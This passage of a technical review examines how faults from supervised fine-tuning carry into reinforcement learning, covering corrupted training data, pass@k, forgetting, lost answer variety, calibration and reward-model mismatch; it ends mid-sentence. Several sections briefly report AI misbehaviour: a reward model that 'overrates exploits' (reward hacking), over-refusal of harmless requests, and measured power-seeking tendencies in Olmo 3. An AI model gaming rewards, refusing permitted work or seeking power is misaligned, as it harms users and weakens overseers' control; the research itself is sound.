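Nearly all of these experiments use a verifiable reward, which limits how far their results apply. In ordinary RLHF, a fault in SFT can affect the reward model as well as the policy, but an answer key does not depend on the SFT model. The experiments therefore show how much SFT damage reinforcement learning can repair when the reward is correct, which is the most favourable case for recovery.

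### What a checker can and can't repair

A checker can only reward correct answers that the model gives. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and one answer is correct. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. This makes the correct answer more likely, even if SFT had made it rare.

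If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the solution in the answer key never reaches the model. (Eight correct answers also give zero, but then there is nothing to repair.)

If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains at least one correct answer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight, this is 57% when $p = 0.1$, 8% when $p = 0.01$ and 0.8% when $p = 0.001$. Repair is slow when correct answers are rare, and a problem with no correct answers contributes nothing. Replacing $G$ with $k$ and averaging this expression over all problems gives pass@k.

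### Errors planted in the examples

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted errors in SFT examples and measured how much of the damage GRPO repaired. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions.

The researchers wanted the errors to resemble those that models make. After a trial run of GRPO, they sorted 601 wrong solutions by hand and found that six types of error covered 94% of them: miscalculations, invented numbers, wrong operations, numbers used in the wrong place, unnecessary steps and missing steps. A pattern-matching program then inserted one type of error into correct solutions.

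In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in the class. To plant an invented number, the program changed the 6 to an 8. It then recalculated the line as 8 × 2 = 16, carried the 16 into the next line and changed the final answer to 24. The altered solution is laid out like a good one, and every step after the planted error is consistent with that error. The program could alter 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions this way.

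Misra and colleagues placed errors in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. With six error types, this gave 360 corrupted settings, plus one with clean data. They then trained each SFT model with the same GRPO setup on the full, uncorrupted set of problems.

Accuracy here is pass@2, the share of test problems solved within two attempts. After SFT alone, it fell from 43.61% with clean examples to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. GRPO then raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption, with averages within half a percentage point of the GRPO result for clean examples.

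| Examples used for SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Fully corrupted GSM8K solutions, average | About 60% |
| Eight correct one-line sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong one-line sums | 69.30% |
| None | 35.00% |

After SFT, accuracy in the worst setting was almost zero, 43.57 points below that of the clean model, yet after GRPO no corrupted setting was more than 1.83 points below the clean one. GRPO needs correct samples to learn from, and two things probably explain how the worst setting recovered when it began with so few. First, accuracy fell furthest when correct reasoning led to a wrong final answer. The worst setting was probably of this kind, in which case the model only had to relearn to copy its own result into the answer line. Second, GRPO sampled about 320,000 answers per run. At a success rate of 1 in 5,000, roughly what the worst test score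 implies, about 64 of those would be correct even if the model never improved.

The one-line sums contain no useful mathematics. Each puts a single addition in the layout of a GSM8K solution, and in the wrong version the addition is false, as in 655 + 115 = 26. Eight of these gave a better start than thousands of correct solutions, which suggests that SFT helped here mainly by teaching the layout. The checker counted a correct answer as wrong unless it followed a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT often produced badly formatted solutions. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the others.

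The best set of correct sums led to 69.8%, slightly above the best set of wrong ones, so the results don't show that wrong sums are better. Misra and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds, so much of the eight-point gap between the two sets of eight may be due to chance. They suggest that full solutions did worse because long training on one style of reasoning narrows what the model tries later. This is plausible, but the sums differed from the full solutions in both content and number, so it's unclear from this experiment which difference mattered.

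They also found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final scores of the corrupted settings were very similar, which left little variation to predict.

The main limitation is that the experiment used one small model and short mathematics problems, with solutions of at most 512 tokens. Correct answers are much harder to find by chance on longer problems. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a three-step solution about once in 8 attempts, but a 30-step solution about once in a billion. Only final answers were checked, so the experiment shows that accuracy recovered but doesn't show that the reasoning became sound.

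### Higher SFT scores and lower final scores

Correct examples can also prepare a model badly. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied how many examples SFT used, which ones, and how often it repeated them. They then ran GRPO and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks.

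In one setting with Llama3-8B, models' scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in their scores after reinforcement learning. Yet developers often choose the SFT model with the best score, assuming it will also be best after reinforcement learning.

Repeating training data was one reason that a higher SFT score did not always lead to a better result after GRPO. Eight passes over the same data gave a better SFT score than two, but a worse result after GRPO. On one benchmark, a model trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after GRPO. However, for the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

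Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. These solutions resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns them quickly and its SFT score rises, but it then improves less from GRPO than a model trained on randomly selected solutions.

Although most kinds of SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score substantially, several of the resulting models scored lower after GRPO than the base model trained directly with GRPO. However, SFT on a mixture of 10,000 of the longest solutions and 10,000 of the shortest gave the project's best final Qwen3 result.

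### Why pass@k and held-out loss predict better

A hypothetical example shows how the SFT score can be misleading. Model A always solves five of ten problems and never solves the other five. Model B solves each of the ten 40% of the time. On a single attempt, A scores 50% and B only 40%, so a developer would choose A. But GRPO cannot improve A, because every group of answers is either all correct or all wrong. Almost every group from B contains both correct and wrong answers, so GRPO could in principle raise its score to 100%. The difference is visible in pass@64, which is still 50% for A but practically 100% for B.

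Kang and colleagues' other predictor is held-out loss, the SFT loss on example solutions excluded from training. A model trained many times on the same solutions gives most of its probability to their wording and methods, and less to other valid solutions. Its accuracy may still rise, because one reliable method is enough to solve a problem. Held-out loss rises too, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. Cutting a good solution's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, for example, raises its loss from 4.6 to 9.2. Held-out loss can therefore show that alternative solutions are becoming less likely before accuracy does.

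Kang and colleagues ranked the SFT models by each measure and compared each ranking with the models' ranking by final score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicted the final ranking perfectly.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
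| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entry for the choice of examples because it can't fairly compare models trained on different examples. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones because they look different, regardless of how well it can solve the problems.

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, but each correlation is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. They also ran GRPO at least four times for each SFT recipe and reported the best result, which may hide that some recipes often fail. Still, pass@64 ranked the models better than the SFT score did in all four comparisons.

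### Wrong content and lost variety

Misra and colleagues found that very bad SFT data did almost no lasting harm, while Kang and colleagues found that good data used badly caused lasting harm. The results differ because SFT left the models able to produce different outputs, and GRPO can only reinforce outputs that a model produces.

Most of the corrupted OLMo models still solved some problems. An average of 13.80% within two attempts corresponds to about 7% per attempt, and if all problems were equally hard, 45% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. The checker rewarded those answers, and the planted errors became rarer. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct wrong content as long as the model sometimes avoids it. Too much repetition teaches correct solutions, but it may leave the model with no other approach to try on problems they don't fit. The checker can then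 mark the answers wrong but has no correct one to reward, and GRPO has no direct way to restore the lost variety. In practice the loss is partial, and Kang and colleagues' repeated-data models still improved, but by less.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the need for correct samples more directly. Small language models had to apply two operations to a five-digit string, in chains of two to four steps. One operation moves the first digit to the end. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in turn changes 52814 to 28145 and then to 58145. Qu varied the SFT data and then ran identical GRPO training three times from each model. A checker rewarded only solutions that were correct at every step.

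In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage of test problems solved within 64 attempts before GRPO. The number after it is the percentage solved on a single attempt after GRPO.

| SFT data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
| Both, plus 100 mixed chains | 18.0 → 45.2 | 7.3 → 31.1 | 63.3 → 97.9 |
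| Both, plus 300 mixed chains | 89.3 → 98.8 | 53.3 → 86.8 | 98.7 → 98.9 |

After SFT on both operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the mixed chains in the test. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from GRPO. With 100 examples of mixed chains in the SFT data, the same GRPO training produced large gains.

The Gemma model is an exception. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet GRPO raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A model that solves no test problems can therefore still solve some training problems, and very few correct answers may be enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

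Training on one problem can also help the model solve others. Before GRPO, the Qwen3 model with 100 mixed chains solved 18% of the test problems in 64 attempts. Afterwards it solved 45% on a single attempt, so it must have learned to solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Because of the zero in GRPO's formula, the model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves, but training on similar problems may still help it solve that one. This works best when the problems share a method, as all of Qu's did.

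The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can harm a strong one. This fits the results for OLMo-2-1B, which needed SFT to learn the answer format, and Qwen3-4B, which often did better without it.

Some evidence also comes from outside mathematics. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained versions of a model to navigate simulated screens, with one to five passes of SFT before reinforcement learning. The version with one pass began reinforcement learning with a lower reward but finished with the highest.

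### Skills that the checker never tests

All these results come from the kind of problem that the model practised during reinforcement learning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested models on rules that differed from those in training. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with "left" and "right".

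Chu and colleagues took a Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model that had already had some SFT and trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. With the new card values, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with more SFT. These figures are for the text versions of the tasks, and the image versions showed the same pattern.

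Reinforcement learning still depended on the SFT stage. Without any SFT, every run on the card game failed because the checker could not score the base model's long, rambling answers. Starting from a model with far too much SFT also failed. That model kept applying the old card values, and reinforcement learning did not restore its ability to follow new ones.

The second failure shows that even a perfect checker can correct only the errors that the training problems expose. Reinforcement learning used only the old rule, under which a model that ignores the stated card values still gets full marks, so the reward did not discourage this fault. Any recovery on other problems is a side effect.

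Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment, starting reinforcement learning from copies of the model saved throughout SFT. During SFT, performance under the new rule peaked early, at about step 140, then declined while performance under the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost ability, but only when it started from copies saved between steps 420 and 1,200, and it rarely beat the early peak. Chu and colleagues had compared reinforcement learning with a late SFT model, so part of the advantage they found for reinforcement learning came from undoing damage that stopping SFT earlier would have prevented.

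The early peak is hard to find. Jin and colleagues located it by testing on the new rule, but a developer can't test every rule that users might bring. The loss on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems kept falling throughout, so it didn't reveal the peak. Kang and colleagues' held-out loss may likewise predict mathematics scores well without revealing damage to other abilities.

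Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of rewards, since reinforcement learning was effective only when the model started out solving roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. The lower limit can't be general, at least for learning the practised task, because Qu's models improved from success rates below 1%.

They saw the same pattern with ordinary benchmarks. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on mathematical reasoning and tested them on other subjects, including science, truthfulness and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from an early peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6, recovering about 85% of the loss. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered only to 43.6, about 36% of the loss.

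Other researchers replying to Chu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalization to its training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that models fail to follow new instructions because the instructions never varied in training. When the researchers varied the training prompts and included written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

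Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that the amount of data helps explain why SFT generalizes less well than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning typically samples several answers per problem, while SFT often uses only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. With one correct answer per problem, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of them contained sound steps. This is further evidence that wrong final answers in SFT data can be harmless or even useful.

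The best SFT model in this experiment did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training answers came from that model. SFT can therefore pass on the gains from reinforcement learning, but this result doesn't show that it can achieve them independently. Both replies also compare SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives, so they show how to avoid the damage but not whether a later stage can repair it.

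### The untested case of a learned reward model

No published experiment appears to have repeated the corruption test with a learned reward model, so the results can't show whether errors compound across the pipeline. Measuring compounding requires four runs, and Misra and colleagues' design includes only the run with no fault and the run with an SFT fault alone. The SFT fault lowered the score by less than two points, but that doesn't rule out compounding. In the earlier invented example, the SFT fault also did almost no damage with a correct reward, but it more than tripled the damage from a faulty one.

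The closest existing experiments did not plant errors in the SFT model. Lu and colleagues' grid included SFT models of different quality, and *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) mixed lower-quality answers into the preference data for a model with 160 million parameters. In the second experiment, RLHF with a learned reward model held up well while DPO got worse, although RLHF did no better than DPO overall. Because that experiment changed only the preference data, it doesn't show what effect a damaged SFT model would have.

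A learned reward model also changes what happens when every answer to a problem is bad. A right-or-wrong checker gives them all 0, so training on that problem stops. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, and GRPO magnifies small differences. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for a wrong answer and a right one. The policy then moves towards whichever bad answer happens to score higher.

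*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in training Llama 3.1 8B to produce formal models of business processes. Without SFT, the model plateaued at a low quality. The paper's explanation is that its answers were so uniformly poor that ranking them gave mostly noise. Running SFT first raised the score for correct syntax by 0.26.

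To fill the gap, researchers could collect comparisons of answers from both a clean and a corrupted SFT model, train a reward model on each set, and run reinforcement learning with all four combinations of SFT model and reward model. The result is hard to predict. If raters notice the planted errors, the corrupted model's answers would provide more examples for training the reward model to penalise them. If both answers in most pairs contain the same error, or raters miss it, the reward model would learn little about that error, and reinforcement learning would not push the policy to stop making it.

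## Measurements of one model after each training stage

Some developers release a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, from every training stage. Anyone can then run the same test on all the checkpoints to see how a skill or fault changed through a real pipeline. The test can also cover qualities that no reward measured, which most of the controlled experiments left out.

Many of these measurements use a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The family's Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards. The developers report gains at each stage.

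A gap between two checkpoints can't be attributed to a single cause, because the data, the computation and the objective all change at once. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings, so the published checkpoints are probably the best of several runs.

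A stage's apparent contribution also depends on the stages before it. In *CALM Before the STORM* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy at turning optimisation problems into mathematics rose from 57.1% to 58.7% after SFT and then to 68.9% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning appears to account for 10.2 of the 11.8 points gained, but these three scores don't show how much it would have improved accuracy without SFT first.

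### SFT loss after reinforcement learning

One thing to measure at every checkpoint is the SFT loss itself. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that reinforcement learning raises it. They assume that the SFT model reproduces the distribution of example answers exactly, and that reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Rearranging the exact solution gives

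$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)} = \log Z(x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}.$$

The SFT loss is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the example answers, which under the first assumption have the same distribution as the SFT model's own. Averaging both sides over those answers therefore gives the change in loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}[r(x,y)]\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}}).$$

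Niu and colleagues call the middle expression $C_1(\beta)$ and use Jensen's inequality to prove that it is never negative. The right-hand side makes this immediate, because it is the KL divergence from the SFT model to the new policy, which is zero only if the two are identical. (It runs in the opposite direction to the penalty used in training, since it averages over the SFT model's answers instead of the new policy's.)

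The result has little to do with reinforcement learning in particular. A model that matches its examples exactly has the lowest possible loss on them, so any change to the model will raise that loss, whether its answers get better or worse. The invented example from the section on mathematical results shows both cases. Its SFT model had an average true reward of 0.645.

| Reward model | $\beta$ | Rise in SFT loss (nats) | True reward after RL |
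|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.769 |
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.881 |
| Overrates exploits | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.369 |

With the correct reward model, the larger rise in loss goes with the better answers.

If the SFT model doesn't match its training examples, reinforcement learning can even lower the loss on them. Suppose contractors wrote only good answers, but the SFT model gives good answers just 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward model and $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 54%. The loss, counting only the kind of answer and not its wording, then falls from 1.20 to 0.62.

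Niu and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether sentences from CoLA, a dataset of 10,657 labelled sentences, are grammatically acceptable. After two passes of SFT, they ran GRPO with a reward of +1 for the right label and −1 for anything else. The SFT loss on test data jumped as soon as GRPO began and eventually exceeded the base model's.

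This matches the theorem's prediction, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Each sentence has one right label, so a model that reproduced the labels exactly would give only right answers, all earning the same reward. The exact solution would leave that policy unchanged, and the loss would not rise. The measured rise must therefore come from something outside the theorem, such as the SFT model's imperfect fit. It may also come from format, since the reward was strict about format and Niu and colleagues note that SFT models may write the labels slightly differently. A model that learned the format the checker required would have a higher SFT loss without labelling any sentence less accurately.

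Some changes of this kind are deliberate. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, describe a 32-billion-parameter medical model whose reinforcement learning included a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. Long example answers become less probable under such a policy. Determining whether the shorter answers are less reliable requires a separate test of accuracy.

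### Reward after further SFT

Niu and colleagues' second theorem reverses the order. Suppose reinforcement learning comes first, and later SFT moves the policy by at least $a$ nats but stays within a fixed distance. With $J$ for average reward, the proof uses the condition

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}}), \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

for every policy $\pi$ within that distance. It follows that SFT costs at least $a\lambda$ in reward.

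The condition is almost the same as the conclusion, because it requires that any move away from the trained policy lower the reward. Niu and colleagues justify it by treating that policy as a local maximum of the reward. But a policy trained with a KL penalty maximises reward minus the penalty, so policies with higher reward usually exist nearby. In the invented example, SFT on only good answers would raise the true reward further. The condition also fails if a problem has two equally good solutions and SFT shifts the policy from one to the other. The theorem therefore shows only that later SFT can lower the reward.

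A weaker result in the same paper does not need this condition. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and SFT moves the policy by at most $B$ nats, average reward can rise by at most $R\sqrt{2B}$. With $R = 1$ and $B = 0.02$, the limit is 0.2, which still allows considerable improvement.

In the matching experiment, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it converged, then gave it two passes of SFT. The reward fell sharply when SFT began and ended at 0.343, compared with 0.385 for the untrained base model. These rewards correspond to accuracies of about 67% and 69%. The scoring accepted the right label in any format, so the drop is better evidence of lost ability than the rise in SFT loss was, though it comes from one very small model on one task. It is also odd that training on correct labels left the model worse at labelling than the base model, so the SFT settings may have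 been part of the problem.

### Forgetting of earlier skills

Forgetting is a fall in performance on an old skill after training on something else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar skill but lowered those scores, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

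The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. To study this with less compute, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method caused it. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

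Reinforcement learning moves the policy less than SFT does because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a checker that accepts both correct answers tends to preserve their proportions, giving 80% and 20%, which puts the new policy 0.7 nats from the old one. If the SFT examples all use the rarer answer, the policy has to move 2.3 nats to match them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the policy closest to the original among those that are always correct.

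They also checked whether learning from wrong answers could explain the difference in forgetting. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that used other models' answers, both right and wrong, behaved like SFT. When they chose the SFT labels in the digit task to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

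If reinforcement learning starts from an SFT model that matches its training examples, this predictor equals the rise in SFT loss in Niu and colleagues' theorem. A large rise could therefore be a sign that other skills have worsened, even when answers on the trained task have improved.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives, so their results don't show what reinforcement learning does to skills that an earlier SFT stage has damaged. A method that keeps the model close to its starting point should tend to preserve such damage, unless the damage lowers the reward. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning undid most of the damage in one model but a smaller part in another, so the amount of recovery seems to vary a lot.

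*RLSR* (2025) measures Llama and Qwen models after SFT and again after reinforcement learning with a reward derived from supervised examples. In all three comparisons, and with both versions of the reward, scores rose on TruthfulQA after reinforcement learning but fell by 2.1 to 5.3 points on Winogrande, a test of common sense. For one model, the average over six benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 42.9 while Winogrande fell by 4.8 points, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the loss.

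*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether models can recall details given earlier in the prompt. It also trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts those details from the model's internal activity. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an Olmo 3 model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, but the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. The model may have kept the information and become worse at using it, although the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove this.

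The same paper tests OLMo-2-7B, a model from the previous generation, after each stage of its pipeline. The base model failed 194 of 400 recall tests, and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning failed 58, 49 and 48. The later stages preserved the improvement from SFT but fixed few of the remaining failures.

### Variety of answers

Variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Researchers usually measure it by sampling 16 answers, converting each to a vector that represents its meaning, and averaging the distances between the vectors.

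Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early stage-by-stage comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The model wrote better summaries after RLHF than after SFT, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise. But after RLHF, its summaries of any one post were much less varied in wording and meaning.

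Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model as RLHF, but its summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more varied. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered quality and reduced variety further. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because the measures they used suit short answers.

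In Kirk and colleagues' comparison, the SFT model and best-of-16 lost the same amount of quality in moving from Reddit posts to news. They argue that if the reward model had also become worse on news, the two declines would have compounded and best-of-16 would have lost more. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and part of that fall may reflect lower agreement among human raters about news summaries. Best-of-16 selection seems to have preserved the SFT model's weakness on news without increasing it.

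In newer models, most of the variety can disappear before reinforcement learning starts. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. The Instruct version answers without writing out its reasoning, and RL-Zero is trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives each change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

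| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO appears to do far more harm in the Instruct version, but this is probably because SFT had left more variety to lose. Think's SFT examples came from two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early collapse to that narrow source. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, used answers from more sources, and typically restored about 40% of the lost variety. A later stage can therefore repair some of this damage if its data are broad enough. However, the two versions differ in both SFT data and starting point, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

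Part of the loss of variety is an improvement, because training removes wrong answers, which tend to differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing by measuring variety again among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test.

A real loss of variety makes extra attempts less useful. On school-level mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's score by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. A single answer from Think was right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, so the loss of variety did little harm on this task. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

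The trade-off between variety and quality is harder to judge when there is no single right answer. Both Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety in story writing, yet an automatic judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78%, which can't be justified as the removal of wrong answers. Telling Think to skip its written reasoning generally didn't restore the variety, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights rather than the answer format.

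### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to an answer or a figure it states in words. OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 show that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but matched it much less well after post-training. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this loss of calibration as a general risk of RLHF, which skews probability towards answers that were already more likely.

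The exact solution shows how this can happen even with a perfect checker. Suppose a model faces many yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and the right answer is yes for 70% of them. A calibrated model gives yes a probability of 70%, and is right 58% of the time if it samples its answers. The checker gives yes an average reward of 0.7 and no an average of 0.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, this difference multiplies the odds of yes by $e^4$, or about 55, so the model says yes 99% of the time. Its accuracy rises to almost 70%, but its confidence is 29 points too high.

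Training rewarded right answers, and the model gives more of them, but users who rely on its confidence are worse off. The information they need may still be recoverable, because the distortion preserves the order of the probabilities. In the same example, questions for which yes is right 60% of the time would end up at 92%. A developer with enough questions whose answers are known could therefore convert 99% back to 70% and 92% back to 60%, but this doesn't help users who see only confident prose.

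### Refusal and other safety behaviour

Measuring refusal fairly requires recording, at every stage, how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that sound harmful. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones after SFT, then 90% and 5% after reinforcement learning. Testing only harmful requests would show a decline, while testing only harmless ones would show a large improvement. The model has become better at distinguishing the two kinds, which is probably what its developers wanted, but it also complies with twice as many harmful requests. Averages that combine safety with other subjects, as Jin and colleagues' did, can't reveal this trade-off.

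*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measures a different safety property, the tendency to favour goals, such as gaining power, that would be useful for almost any other purpose. GPT-4o judged the answers that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model gave to 76 test items. The tendency appeared in 27 answers after SFT and in 17 after reinforcement learning. Between the two stages, 17 items lost it and seven gained it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for a decline is moderate. The tendency also declined in the 7-billion-parameter model. These results reveal little about refusal, since a model can avoid power-seeking answers and still help with a harmful request.

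Olmo 3 remained almost insensitive to fabricated statistics at every training stage, although its judgement of methods improved during reinforcement learning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests how well models judge the reliability of sources, on a scale where zero means no discrimination. Sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of a source's method was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics was 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 at the same stages. The last two values are distinguishable from zero, but the improvement is tiny.

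## Trials of methods that correct or remove the mismatch

If removing a mismatch between two stages improves the final model, the mismatch probably caused part of the loss. It is harder to tell how large a part when errors compound. In the invented example with exploits, the two faults together cut the true reward from 0.769 to 0.462. Repairing only the reward model recovers practically all of that loss, and repairing only the SFT model recovers 71% of it. These shares add up to far more than 100% because each fault does its full damage only when the other is present. Repairing one stage successfully therefore doesn't prove that the other was sound.

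Real remedies also tend to change other things besides the mismatch, such as the amount of data, the amount of training and how far the policy can move. A gain is good evidence about the mismatch only if those other changes can't explain it.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues, who argued that a reward model fitted to the SFT model's answers becomes the wrong approximation as the policy changes, also tested a correction. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), pauses reinforcement learning at intervals and retrains the reward model on the original comparisons. It multiplies each comparison's loss by

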